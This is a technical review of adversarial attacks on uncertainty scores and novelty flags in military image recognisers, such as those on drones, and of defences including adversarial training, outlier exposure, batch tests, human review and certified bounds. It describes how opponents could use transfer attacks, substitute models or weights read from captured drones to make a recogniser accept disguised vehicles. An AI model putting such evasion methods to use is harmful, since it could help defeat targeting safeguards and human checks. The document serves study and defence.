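*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) notes that a company offering a recogniser online can limit how many queries each user sends. A drone is much harder to query. Each physical query would mean repainting a vehicle and waiting for the drone to fly over it again, and the drone does not send its confidence score to the opponent. At most, the opponent sees whether the drone attacks. That depends on the detector, the predicted class, the novelty flag and perhaps a human decision, so the opponent can infer little about the score from it. Queries become practical if the opponent obtains a working copy of the recogniser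 and can read its outputs in a laboratory.

### Low uncertainty that transfers between model types

Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, tested whether a misleadingly low uncertainty score can itself transfer. They wanted to attack Bayesian networks, but the uncertainty of such a network changes so abruptly from one image to the next that it is hard to optimise directly. They used a Gaussian process classifier as a smoother substitute and looked for the smallest change that satisfied two conditions:

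$$\min_{\delta}\|\delta\|_2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathrm{conf}(x+\delta)>0.95,\quad u(x+\delta)\le u(x).$$

The attacked image therefore had to get a wrong label with more than 95 percent confidence, and its uncertainty could be no higher than the original's. The tasks were small, with two classes each: spam and ordinary email, pairs of handwritten digits, and pairs of clothing items. The attack always succeeded against the substitute, although confidence was often just below the target, at about 94.8 percent.

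The second condition barely increased the average change the attacker had to make. The average stayed at 0.053 for the digits 1 and 9, and rose from 0.029 to 0.030 for 3 and 8.

Grosse and colleagues then tried the images on a Gaussian process trained on other data, an ordinary network and a Bayesian network, and accuracy dropped on all three. The Bayesian network tended to be uncertain when it misclassified clean images or images from Carlini and Wagner's label attack, which the researchers had built on an ordinary network and tuned to transfer. But it was often confident and certain when it misclassified the images built on the Gaussian process. Grosse and colleagues conclude that different Bayesian models learn similar features for uncertainty, so their uncertainty scores cannot serve as a defence.

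This is good evidence that low uncertainty can transfer between model types, but not that it does so reliably for unfamiliar objects. The images all came from known classes and usually had low uncertainty to begin with. For an unfamiliar vehicle, requiring uncertainty no higher than the original's would leave the score above the threshold $\tau$. The attacker would have to require $u(x+\delta)\le\tau$ instead, which may take a larger change. The Bayesian network also gave low confidence to some images it still classified correctly.

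### An attack that sees only labels

Galil and El-Yaniv, in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*, combined transfer with a few queries. Their limited-access attack works as follows:

1. Ask the target for its predicted label, but not its confidence.
2. Compute on an ensemble of substitutes how each pixel affects confidence in that label.
3. Take one step that raises confidence if the label is wrong and lowers it if the label is right.
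4. Check that the target still gives the same label. If it doesn't, halve the step and try again, up to 15 times.

The table gives the error rate on ImageNet, averaged over all confidence thresholds, in percent. The budget was 0.005.

| Target | No attack | Substitutes of other architectures | Substitutes of the same architecture | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 7.0 | not tested | 43.7 | 55.5 |
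| One EfficientNet-B0 | 6.9 | 18.5 | not tested | 55.3 |
| Five ResNet-50s | 6.4 | 18.2 | 27.9 | about 50 |

Access to the weights matters much less when the attacker knows the architecture. Against the single ResNet-50, an attacker with ten substitute networks of the same architecture did most of the damage that a white-box attack did. When the substitutes had different architectures from the target, the attack on EfficientNet needed a budget of 0.05 to roughly match what a white-box attack achieved with 0.0005. This hundredfold difference may overstate the value of secrecy, because the attack takes only one step and Galil and El-Yaniv expect a multi-step version to be more efficient.

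The attacker did not need to know which uncertainty score the target used either. Galil and El-Yaniv attacked Monte Carlo dropout by raising or lowering the softmax confidence of substitute models, without any dropout. For MobileNetV2, the average error rate rose from 9.5 to 21.3 percent, compared with a rise from 9.0 to 23.7 percent when the target used softmax confidence. Averaging 30 dropout passes instead of 10 made no real difference.

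All the images belonged to known classes, and part of the damage came from lowering confidence in correct answers, which doesn't help an unfamiliar vehicle avoid being flagged. In one respect, though, an unfamiliar vehicle is an easier case. Galil and El-Yaniv's attacker has to know the true label to decide whether to raise or lower confidence, but with an unfamiliar vehicle the attacker always wants to raise it. It doesn't matter if the label changes along the way, so the attacker could skip the queries and raise the substitutes' confidence in their own top class.

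### Transfer against a novelty flag

*HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) provides a more direct test, using attacks that changed unfamiliar images to make a detector accept them. Two detectors, HALO and ATD, were each tested on images made to attack the other. Both had already been trained to resist attacks on the flag for unfamiliar images. The attacks had 40 steps and a budget of 8/255. The table shows AUROC when only the unfamiliar images were attacked.

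| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Target | No attack | White-box | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | HALO | 0.857 | 0.679 | 0.783 |
| | ATD | 0.843 | 0.677 | 0.777 |
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | HALO | 0.950 | 0.817 | 0.904 |
| | ATD | 0.922 | 0.797 | 0.873 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | HALO | 0.678 | 0.431 | 0.624 |
| | ATD | 0.570 | 0.397 | 0.517 |
| CIFAR-100 / house numbers | HALO | 0.836 | 0.579 | 0.784 |
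| | ATD | 0.782 | 0.567 | 0.683 |

The transferred attacks lowered AUROC every time, but only 20 to 46 percent as much as the white-box attacks did. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also ran a version of Square Attack against HALO, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar images and 1,000 tries per image. AUROC fell to 0.784 for CIFAR-100 and 0.897 for house numbers, about the same as with the transferred attacks.

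An opponent could do better than this, because the attack was an ordinary white-box method with nothing added to improve transfer. The two detectors also scored uncertainty differently, HALO by softmax confidence and ATD with a separate network. It is unclear how well the result applies to detectors without robust training.

Obadinma and colleagues tested transfer only for the attack that lowers confidence. They left out the overconfidence attack because the networks were already so accurate that there was little room for it to skew their confidence. Images made using a vision transformer reduced a ResNet's average confidence from 0.92 to 0.73, whereas images made by querying the ResNet directly reduced it to 0.47.

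### Frigates that look civilian

Løkken, Aurdal and colleagues at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment compared attacks made with different levels of access to the classifier. In *Investigating robustness of adversarial camouflage (AC) for naval vessels* (2020), they trained networks to generate patterns that would make a classifier label a frigate as civilian. They inserted the patterns digitally into part of each photograph, with slight transparency and blurred edges to imitate paint.

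The classifiers were standard ResNets of different depths. Some were trained on 3,600 pictures of frigates and cruise ships, others on 93,000 pictures of many military and civilian ships. Every test used the same six photographs of frigates. As a control, the researchers pasted a checkerboard or parts of cruise ships into the photographs, and all the classifiers still identified the ships as military with high confidence.

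A pattern optimised against an 18-layer ResNet trained on the frigate and cruise ship set fooled that network on five of the six photographs. It worked on only one photograph against a 34-layer network trained on the same set. It had no effect on the networks trained on the larger set, including one with the same 18-layer architecture.

In the other direction, a pattern optimised on the larger set fooled the 18-layer frigate and cruise ship network on one photograph. Løkken and colleagues suggest that this direction worked better because the larger training set included the smaller one. The 50-layer networks did not fit the expected order. One was apparently more vulnerable to a pattern made from different data than the other was to a pattern made from its own data. The researchers call the results inconclusive because they used only six photographs.

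They also optimised one pattern against four ResNets at once. Each of the four then labelled at least two frigates as civilian and at least one as military, often with low confidence. One pattern can therefore affect several known classifiers, but the test used the same four networks, so it doesn't show that the pattern would work on others. A novelty flag would also refer the uncertain cases to an analyst, who would probably recognise the frigate.

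### How much secrecy protects

Even partial secrecy can help the defender. Fenaux and colleagues tested nine transfer attacks on 181 image classifiers, some with defences such as adversarial training and some without. Attacks worked best when the substitute and the target were both defended or both undefended. Against undefended CIFAR-10 models, undefended substitutes lowered accuracy by 49 percentage points more than the best defended substitute. Against defended models, even the weakest defended substitute did better than undefended ones by 4.6 points. An attacker who doesn't know whether the target is defended may therefore choose the wrong kind of substitute. But Fenaux and colleagues warn that earlier studies used only undefended substitutes and so underestimated the damage from transfer attacks by a factor of up to 3.73.

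Other studies may overestimate how often these attacks succeed. *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting* (Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues, 2025) found that researchers often give the attacker the target model's training data and number of classes, which inflates the results. This applies to the ImageNet experiments of Galil and El-Yaniv and to the exchange between HALO and ATD, where the substitute models had the same classes and largely the same training images as the target models. An army that keeps its sensor data secret should be harder to attack than those models were.

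A recogniser's training data and design may not be secret in practice. The Norwegian classifiers used standard architectures and photographs from a public website for ship enthusiasts, so an opponent could build close copies without stealing anything. Battlefield data is harder to get, but both sides in a war can film the same vehicles on the same ground. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports on a plan by the company Enabled Intelligence to train targeting models on 500,000 hours of such footage. An opponent with its own recordings may not need that collection to train a useful substitute model.

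An attacker who captures the equipment may not need a substitute model. On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone that chose its own target killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. According to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026), which draws on reporting by The New York Times, wreckage from this and other Molniya attacks contained unencrypted Nvidia Jetson Orin computers. Ukrainian officials said they could read the terrain images used for navigation and the code that determined which objects to attack. The wreckage contained no radio antennas, so the drones must have carried their recognition networks on board. Anyone who can read the rest of the software can probably copy the networks' weights too. Nvidia describes the Jetson Orin as an inexpensive model for civilian robotics, according to Izvestia Ukraine's *Американські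 мікрокомп'ютери Nvidia виявлено в уламках збитих російських дронів* (2026), so the hardware to run a copy should be easy to find.

DroneXL lists three other Russian weapon types with the same module, but shared hardware doesn't prove that they share a recogniser. Not every capture exposes a recogniser, either. Tom's Hardware's *Iran could potentially reverse-engineer captured US underwater drone* reports that Iran seized an American underwater drone that the US Navy called defective and unclassified. Encryption would make the weights harder to copy, but an opponent with a working unit might still be able to show it images and record its outputs.

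A developer who learns that a recogniser has been captured can retrain it, but the captured copy may remain a close substitute for the new version if the architecture and data stay the same. In Galil and El-Yaniv's test on five ResNet-50s, separately trained networks of the same architecture were clearly better substitutes than networks of other designs. Changing the architecture as well would therefore make the captured copy less useful to an attacker, though it would probably still be of some use.

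## Training and added detectors as defences

A developer who retrains a recogniser can include attacked images in the training data, so that the network learns to classify them correctly. This is adversarial training, the standard defence against label attacks. It solves a min-max problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),y\big)\Big].$$

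For each training image $x$ with true class $y$, the inner step searches, usually by projected gradient descent, for the change within the attack budget that gives the largest loss $L$. The outer step adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to reduce the loss on the changed images. The two steps alternate, so each attack targets the current weights.

### What training against label attacks leaves out

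The loss is large when the true class has a low probability, so the inner step always pushes that probability down. It never produces a change that raises the probability from 0.6 to 0.99, because that would lower the loss. The training data also contain no unfamiliar vehicles, so the formula does not directly penalise a network for becoming certain about an altered picture of one.

In their 2024 paper, Ledda and colleagues share the concern that training a network to resist label changes may not protect it from overconfidence attacks. Entropy is highest at the boundary between classes, so a network that keeps images from crossing the boundary also limits how far an attacker can raise their entropy. But entropy is lowest away from the boundary, and resisting label changes doesn't stop an attacker from moving images there. Ledda and colleagues argue that adversarial training still helps against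 overconfidence attacks because it makes the network less confident to begin with.

Their proof covers two classes. Let $z$ be the true probability of the first class for a given image. With unlimited data, ordinary training leads the network to output exactly $z$. If an attacker can shift the output by $\beta$, adversarial training leads it to output

$$z-\beta(2z-1),$$

which is closer to one half. With $z=0.9$ and $\beta=0.1$, the network outputs 0.82 instead of 0.9, and entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.47 nats. An attacker who wants to reach a given low entropy then has further to go.

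This helps less than it seems if the operator sets the threshold $\tau$ from familiar images. Adversarial training raises the entropy of those images too, so a threshold that flags 5 percent of them rises, and the attacker no longer has to push entropy down to the old level. A smaller change in entropy for a given change in the image would protect the flag, but the theorem doesn't establish this. The proof also assumes unlimited data, which removes epistemic uncertainty, the kind an unfamiliar vehicle should raise. Ledda and colleagues treat the theory as a guide rather than a full account.

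### How adversarially trained networks held up

The measurements by Ledda and colleagues are better evidence. They took 23 published, adversarially trained networks, 15 for CIFAR-10 and 8 for ImageNet, and ran 150-step attacks to raise and to lower the entropy of each network's predictions. On CIFAR-10, at a budget of 8/255, the average uncertainty span (the gap between the lowest and highest entropy the attacks reached) was between 0.34 and 0.92 nats for 14 of the networks, out of a possible 2.30. The other network's span was only 0.15, but they mark that figure as unreliable because the network's design is known to hide gradients from an attacker.

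They also tested six of the CIFAR-10 networks against overconfidence attacks on unfamiliar images. The test mixed 8,000 familiar images with 800 from ten CIFAR-100 classes that resemble the familiar ones. The table lists the networks by their accuracy under label attacks.

| Network | Accuracy under label attack | Average uncertainty span | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 4/255 | AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
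| A | 70.7% | 0.37 | 0.836 | 0.767 | 0.674 |
| B | 67.7% | 0.35 | 0.816 | 0.744 | 0.651 |
| C | 67.3% | 0.38 | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.655 |
| D | 66.6% | 0.56 | 0.818 | 0.741 | 0.642 |
| E | 66.1% | 0.56 | 0.830 | 0.764 | 0.676 |
| F | 63.9% | 0.92 | 0.840 | 0.587 | 0.348 |

Networks A to E kept a usable ranking, whereas the same attack budget can push the AUROC of undefended networks close to zero. But the ranking is less useful when unfamiliar objects are rare. AUC-PR for these five networks fell from about 0.3 to between 0.12 and 0.13, where chance is 0.09 in this mix.

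Network F shows the risk of choosing a network from published scores. It had the best AUROC of the six without an attack, and its accuracy under label attack was only about two points below network E's. Under the overconfidence attack, its ranking inverted. Its uncertainty span, the largest of all 15 CIFAR-10 networks, would have revealed this weakness. Yet F did best of the six when the unfamiliar images were handwritten digits, with AUROC falling only from 0.943 to 0.914. A developer who tested the flag on objects very unlike the training data would have picked the worst network for objects that resemble that data.

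All of this concerns entropy from single networks. Ledda and colleagues left ensembles and Bayesian networks for later work, partly because few published robust models are of those types.

### Keeping the evidence stable

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (July 2026) puts uncertainty into the training objective itself. Its method, evidential adversarial training, uses a network that outputs Dirichlet parameters $\alpha_k$, and works with their logarithms, $\eta_k=\log\alpha_k$. For each training image it does the following:

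1. Compute $\eta$ for the unaltered image.
2. Search within the budget for the altered image whose $\eta$ differs most from it.
3. Adjust the weights to fit the true class on the unaltered image and to shrink the difference found in step 2.

Aligning the logarithms $\eta_k$ limits changes in both the class probabilities and the total evidence. If no $\eta_k$ moves by more than $\rho$, the total $S$ changes by a factor of at most $e^{\rho}$, and each class probability by a factor of at most $e^{2\rho}$. In the earlier example, an attacker lowered $u$ from 0.77 to 0.07 by raising the evidence for one class from 0.4 to 40, which changed one logarithm by 3.4. If training had limited that change to 0.5, $u$ could not have fallen below 0.46. Aligning the $\alpha_k$ directly instead of their logarithms gave clearly worse results.

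The main comparison used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and AutoAttack, a standard set of strong label attacks. Averaged over clean and attacked images, accuracy was 71.8 percent, compared with 70.3 percent for the best earlier method. AUGRC is the share of images that the system both accepts and gets wrong, averaged over all thresholds. The average AUGRC fell from 7.68 to 6.52 percent.

The comparison also suggests that resisting label attacks and ranking errors well are separate abilities. One recent method, IKL-AT, had higher average accuracy than plain adversarial training (69.9 against 68.1 percent) but a worse AUGRC (8.00 against 7.85). At a 5 percent risk of error, three strong earlier methods could accept only 18 to 26 percent of the attacked images.

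The evidence for a novelty flag is weaker than these figures suggest. The tests, including those in the supplement, vary the label attack, budget, architecture and dataset, but they use only images from known classes, and none of the attacks targets the uncertainty score. The limit on $u$ applies only where training has kept the logarithms stable, and training did that on familiar images. Whether they remain stable for a vehicle type the network never saw is unknown, but this is probably easy to test because the code is public.

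The method's search in step 2 targets the evidence, but in the supplement, an ordinary label attack in its place gave almost the same accuracy and a slightly better AUGRC (6.38 instead of 6.67). The benefit therefore seems to come from the alignment in step 3 rather than from training against attacks on uncertainty. Kopetzki and colleagues had found that training evidential networks directly on uncertainty attacks mostly made them flag everything.

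### Training on attacked unfamiliar images

Another approach gives the network examples of unfamiliar objects during training, a technique called outlier exposure, and attacks those examples too. The objective gains a second term:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{familiar}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L(x+\delta,y)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{outlier}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}L_{\text{out}}(x+\delta)\Big].$$

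Here $L_{\text{out}}$ is large when the network treats an outlier as familiar, so its inner maximum is an overconfidence attack, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. ACET did this with noise images in 2018. The later detectors ALOE, ATOM and ATD used photographs. ATD comes from Azizmalayeri and colleagues, whose 2022 paper has the blunt title *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*

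How well this training works depends heavily on which outliers the developer uses. ALOE and ATD usually use everyday photographs from Tiny ImageNet. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) retrained both with house numbers, handwritten digits or noise instead. Detection of CIFAR-100 images became notably worse, especially under attack.

They explain this with a simple model. Familiar data form a bell-shaped cloud around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the real unfamiliar objects form a similar cloud at distance 4. The training outliers lie in the same direction at distance $D$. The best boundary between familiar data and training outliers is halfway, at $D/2$. Suppose the attacker can move an object by 0.5.

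- If $D=4$, the boundary is at 2. The detector misses 2 percent of unfamiliar objects without an attack and 7 percent with one.
- If $D=7$, the boundary is at 3.5, only just inside the unfamiliar cloud. The detector misses 31 percent without an attack and 50 percent with one.

Training outliers should be varied and close to the familiar classes. If they are too far away, the network learns a boundary that leaves too much room around those classes, and a small change to an unfamiliar object is enough to move it inside. If they all lie on one side of the familiar classes, the detector can miss every unfamiliar object on the opposite side.

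RODEO generates such outliers. It takes the name of a familiar class, such as "screw", and finds related words ("nail") and damaged versions ("broken screw"). An image generator then alters pictures of the familiar class until they match the new words, and a filter discards images that still look familiar. A classifier learns by adversarial training to separate the familiar images from the generated ones, and its probability for the outlier class is the uncertainty score. Mirzaei and colleagues report gains of up to 50 percent over earlier methods in AUROC under attack, and competitive results without an attack. The attacks they tested included one with 1,000 steps.

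A military developer could try the same with "tank" and "self-propelled gun", and it might work well for photographs. But the generator and the model that guides it learned from ordinary images and captions, so radar images would probably need new versions of both. The generated vehicles would also reflect what the generator already associates with those words, and a launcher with an unusual shape may be unlike any of them.

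### Detectors added after training

Retraining is slow, and a buyer may not have the means to do it. Added detectors work on a finished network. ROSS, from Stoica and colleagues, extends median smoothing. It computes an ordinary familiarity score for 25 noisy copies of each image and uses both the median $m$ of the scores and their typical spread $d$ around it. The final score, which is high for familiar images, is

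$$\min(s,m)+\max(0,\,m-s)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big),$$

where $s$ is a level that 95 percent of familiar images exceed. Above that level, a stable image gets a bonus. The idea is that noise changes the score of a familiar image less than that of an unfamiliar one.

With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, an attack at 8/255 on a standard score lowered its average AUROC over six sets of unfamiliar images to 0.035, which means it ranked familiar and unfamiliar images almost entirely the wrong way round. With ROSS added, AUROC under attack was 0.543, slightly better than chance. More noise makes the detector more resistant to attack but less accurate without one. With a quarter of the usual noise, AUROC was 0.912 without an attack and 0.189 with one. With two and a half times the usual noise, the figures were 0.588 and 0.505, so the attack had less effect mainly because the detector was already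 close to chance without it.

The results below are for networks trained on CIFAR-10. The ATD and HALO figures come from the white-box version of the exchange of attacks by Lyons Keenan and colleagues.

| Defence | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, no attack | AUROC, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training on labels only (networks A to E) | ten CIFAR-100 classes | 0.82–0.84 | 0.64–0.68 |
| ATD (trained on attacked outliers) | CIFAR-100 | 0.843 | 0.677 |
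| HALO (also trained against attacks on the flag) | CIFAR-100 | 0.857 | 0.679 |
| ROSS (added to an ordinary network) | average of six sets | 0.847 | 0.543 |

The comparison is rough because the unfamiliar images, networks and attacks all differ. Still, plain adversarial training performs about as well as the two detectors built for this exact attack, which supports the claim by Ledda and colleagues that a special defence may not be needed. The results also suggest that none of these methods can score much above a little under 0.7 when the attack's changes to the image are barely visible.

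The ROSS figure may be too high because the attack followed the gradient of the ordinary score, not of ROSS itself. Stoica and colleagues also tried an attack aimed at ROSS, averaging over the random noise, and found it weaker, with AUROC about 3 points higher than under the standard attack. But this was a brief test of one kind of adaptation, with five copies per image at 4/255. The bonus for a small spread deserves more attention, because an attacker who moves an image deep into a region where the network is steadily confident would receive it. With their setting of $\lambda=0.05$, a spread of 0.05 doubles the part of the score above $s$, and a spread of 0.01 multiplies it by six.

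Newer detectors are only partly effective against attacks. *TriScore* (October 2026) combines three signals and had the best average AUROC of 16 detectors on each of four networks. Its average was still only 0.72 on one network and 0.62 on another, even though the ten attacks in the test were label attacks that took no account of the detector. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) shows a similar partial recovery for a detector that compares each image with a handful of normal examples. An attack cut the detector's AUROC from above 0.75 to between 0.21 and 0.34 on three sets of inspection photographs. With four normal examples for comparison, the defence raised it to 0.76, 0.62 and 0.59.

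None of these methods comes with a proof, unlike certified training, which builds a provable limit on the score into the network.

### Testing a batch instead of one image

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, June 2026) tests images in batches rather than one at a time. It compares a batch of incoming images with a reference set of clean ones to check whether both could come from the same source. The test measures how widely the network's internal features spread across the batch and how each image's features react to random noise.

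To set the threshold, the software pools the two sets and randomly splits the pool into two new sets many times, computing the difference between them each time. It flags the batch if the real difference exceeds 95 percent of the differences from the random splits. A clean batch is guaranteed to be flagged at most 5 percent of the time.

Against ordinary label attacks on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, USAD flagged essentially every batch of ten attacked images, while an older batch test flagged 29 percent. Zhou and colleagues then built an adaptive attack designed to change the label while keeping the batch statistics normal. USAD still flagged 82 percent of batches of ten and 99.8 percent of batches of twenty. This is among the stronger results in this literature against an adaptive attacker, but it applies to batches in which every image is attacked.

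USAD is less likely to detect an attack when fewer images in a batch are attacked. In batches of 50 under the ordinary attack, its detection rate was 90 percent when 20 images were attacked and 35 percent when 10 were. If only one in 50 were attacked, as might happen with a single disguised launcher in a day's footage, the rate would presumably be close to the false-alarm rate. The spread measurement alone did better on batches with few attacked images, at 78 percent with 10 attacked. But it was easier to evade, and the adaptive attack cut its detection rate on batches of ten from 100 to 19 percent.

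If the operator filled a batch with frames of the same vehicle, the guarantee would no longer hold, because it relies on the batch being a random draw from the same mix as the reference set. Fifty frames of one ordinary truck vary much less than fifty pictures of different vehicles, so the test would tend to flag every truck. A reference set of single-vehicle sequences might fix that, but it would require collecting new data for each sensor and type of ground.

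There is also a delay while the batch fills, and flagging a batch doesn't identify the object at fault. Zhou and colleagues show how to rank the images in a batch by their contribution to the alarm, but the guarantee doesn't cover the ranking. Harmless changes, which might include the first snow of the year, can also set off the test. Zhou and colleagues present USAD as a monitor that can trigger other defences or send traffic to a person, which seems right. A unit could use it to detect that somebody is attacking its recogniser, but not to decide whether to trust the answer about the vehicle now in view.

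It's also unclear how well the test would work against an overconfidence attack. Zhou and colleagues expect attacked images to lie near class boundaries, where noise disturbs the features. This fits a label attack that stops soon after it succeeds, but an overconfidence attack moves the image away from the boundary.

### A second sensor or a person as an independent check

All the defences so far use the same image and the same network, or a similar one. A check that fails for different reasons could add more protection. Suppose two checks each miss 20 percent of attacked vehicles. If the misses are independent, both checks miss 4 percent of the vehicles. That rises to 12 percent if the misses have a correlation of 0.5, and to 20 percent, the same as with one check, if they always coincide.

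An attack made for one sensor may not work on a second, since the patterns that van Lier and colleagues made for one kind of camera lost most of their effect on the other. But an opponent can design a single patch or decoy for several sensors, as *CDUPatch* did for visible and infrared cameras. Tests with an attack made for one sensor are therefore weak evidence of how a system would perform against an opponent who knows it has two.

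How the system combines the sensors also matters. Suppose the camera and radar networks both give the unfamiliar vehicle evidence of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and an attack on the camera raises its first number to 40. If the system adds the evidence from both sensors, $u$ is 0.07 and the vehicle passes. If it keeps the scores separate and refers the vehicle when either is high, the radar's 0.77 still triggers the flag. Keeping them separate also leads to more referrals, because two independent flags that each stop 5 percent of familiar vehicles will together stop nearly 10 percent.

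The second source can also be something other than an image. Reifschneider checks a boat's label against its speed, which doesn't depend on the boat's paint. An attacker can often evade this check by taking an indirect route, but that takes longer, and the delay has some value to the defender.

Human review is a nearly independent check against some attacks but not others. A change of 8/255 per pixel can turn a network's doubt into certainty, but the picture looks almost the same to an analyst. A dummy launcher may fool the analyst too, since its makers designed it to fool people. With radar, the analyst may not be able to read the image at all.

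The larger problem is that the analyst may see only flagged images. An attack that lowers the score then also prevents the review, so both checks fail together. Reviewing every answer before anyone acts on it would make the checks independent again, but it would lose the labour savings the flag was meant to provide. An option that takes less labour is to also send the analyst a random sample of the accepted images. With a 5 percent sample, a single disguised vehicle has a 95 percent chance of escaping review. If the opponent uses the same trick on twenty vehicles, the chance that at least one reaches an analyst is 64 percent, and the opponent cannot reduce that chance by manipulating the score.

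## Mathematical guarantees and their limits

A defence that has survived every attack so far may still fail against the next one. ACET, which trains a network on outliers altered by an attack, is an example. In 2020, Bitterwolf and colleagues trained an ACET network on CIFAR-10 and attacked it with CIFAR-100 photographs, changing each pixel by up to 0.01. The AUROC was still 0.745. A year later, Meinke and colleagues retrained ACET with a different network and different outliers, and the AUROC was 0.040 with the same limit on pixel changes. They found that ACET training sometimes produces almost no robustness.

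A certificate replaces the search for attacks with a proof. For a novelty flag based on confidence, it states that for a particular unfamiliar image $x$,

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}\;\max_k\; p_k(x+\delta)\;\le\; c .$$

If the system accepts only answers with a confidence above $c$, no change within the budget can make it accept its answer for this image. Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network with a certificate of 22.7 percent for the chimpanzee photograph described earlier, at a budget of 0.01. The lowest possible confidence with ten classes is 10 percent.

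Most certificates cover the predicted label rather than the model's confidence. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) distinguishes a certificate that the top class stays the same from one that limits the confidence. A label certificate is no use for an unfamiliar vehicle, because every label the model can assign is wrong. As Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) note in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certified networks, such a certificate may only prove that a confidently wrong model stays confidently wrong.

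### Interval bounds with two neurons

Interval bound propagation computes $c$ by passing ranges of values through the network instead of single values. Consider an image with two pixels, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and a small network that estimates the probability that the image is familiar:

$$h_1=\max(0,\,2x_1-x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,2x_2-x_1),\quad g=1-3h_1-3h_2,\quad p(\text{in}\mid x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-g}} .$$

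If both pixels are 0.5, both neurons are 0.5, $g$ is −2 and the probability is 0.12. With a budget of 0.05, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Each pixel can be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.55.
2. The first neuron is lowest when $x_1$ is 0.45 and $x_2$ is 0.55, which gives 0.35. It is highest in the opposite case, which gives 0.65. The second neuron has the same range.
3. Both neurons lower $g$, so $g$ is highest when both are at 0.35. That gives −1.1, and a probability of 0.25.

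No change within the budget can therefore raise the probability above 0.25. For a layer with weights $W$ and constants $b$, the general rule is

$$\overline{h}=\sigma(W_+\overline{x}+W_-\underline{x}+b),\qquad \underline{h}=\sigma(W_+\underline{x}+W_-\overline{x}+b),$$

where bars above and below mark the upper and lower limits, $W_+$ and $W_-$ hold the positive and negative weights, and $\sigma$ sets negative results to zero.

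The limit of 0.25 is valid but too pessimistic. The first neuron reaches 0.35 only if $x_1$ is low and $x_2$ is high, and the second only if $x_1$ is high and $x_2$ is low. No image can meet both conditions, so the highest probability an attacker can reach is 0.15. The gap between the calculated limit and the true maximum grows from layer to layer, and for a deep network with ordinary training the bounds are usually too loose to prove anything.

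### Training a network to have tight bounds

Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore included these bounds in training. For each outlier, their method, GOOD, computes an upper limit on the gap between every pair of raw class scores and penalises the largest of these limits. If all the gaps stay near zero across the whole perturbation budget, the classifier's confidence stays nearly equal across classes.

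The outliers came from a collection of 50 million small photographs, some of which showed CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence on those photographs also lowered confidence on familiar images. A variant, GOOD-80, applies the certified penalty only to the 80 percent of outliers with the lowest bounds and an ordinary confidence penalty to the rest.

In the table, the attacked AUROC comes from the strongest attack found, and the guaranteed AUROC uses the certified limit for each unfamiliar image. The true worst-case AUROC lies between the two.

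| Familiar / unfamiliar images (budget) | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers / CIFAR-10 (0.03) | ordinary | 95.5% | 0.952 | 0.111 | 0 |
| | GOOD | 96.3% | 0.997 | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 (0.01) | ordinary | 90.1% | 0.843 | 0.130 | 0 |
| | GOOD-80 | 90.1% | 0.856 | 0.482 | 0.423 |
| | GOOD | 90.1% | 0.700 | 0.547 | 0.542 |
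| Digits / letters (0.3) | ordinary | 99.4% | 0.880 | 0.314 | 0 |
| | GOOD | 98.7% | 0.990 | 0.538 | 0.033 |

The guarantee is nearly perfect when the unfamiliar images look nothing like the familiar ones. For CIFAR-100, the closest case to a new vehicle type, it is at best slightly above chance, and detection without an attack gets much worse. The results on letters show that a method can detect unfamiliar images well without an attack and still provide no useful guarantee, though the attack budget of 0.3 is very large.

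Accuracy barely dropped, which is unusual. Bitterwolf and colleagues cite a network with certified labels on CIFAR-10 that reached only 71.2 percent accuracy at a slightly smaller budget. But GOOD works only with fairly shallow networks, and its 90 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 is well below that of a standard network.

Meinke and colleagues removed that restriction with ProoD, the design described earlier in which a separate network estimates $p(\text{in}\mid x)$. Only this small network needs interval bounds. The recogniser can't give any class a probability above 1, so the final confidence is at most

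$$\frac{K-1}{K}\max_{\|\delta\|\le\epsilon}p(\text{in}\mid x+\delta)+\frac{1}{K}.$$

With ten classes and the limit of 0.25 from the two-pixel example, that is 0.33. The next table uses a budget of 0.01 throughout. The animals are nine types from ImageNet.

| Familiar / unfamiliar images | Training | Accuracy | AUROC, no attack | Attacked | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 / house numbers | ordinary | 95.0% | 0.938 | 0.003 | 0 |
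| | ProoD | 95.0% | 0.983 | 0.541 | 0.533 |
| CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 77.4% | 0.777 | 0.004 | 0 |
| | ProoD | 77.2% | 0.766 | 0.174 | 0.173 |
| Animals / aircraft | ordinary | 96.3% | 0.926 | 0.000 | 0 |
| | ProoD | 97.3% | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.674 |

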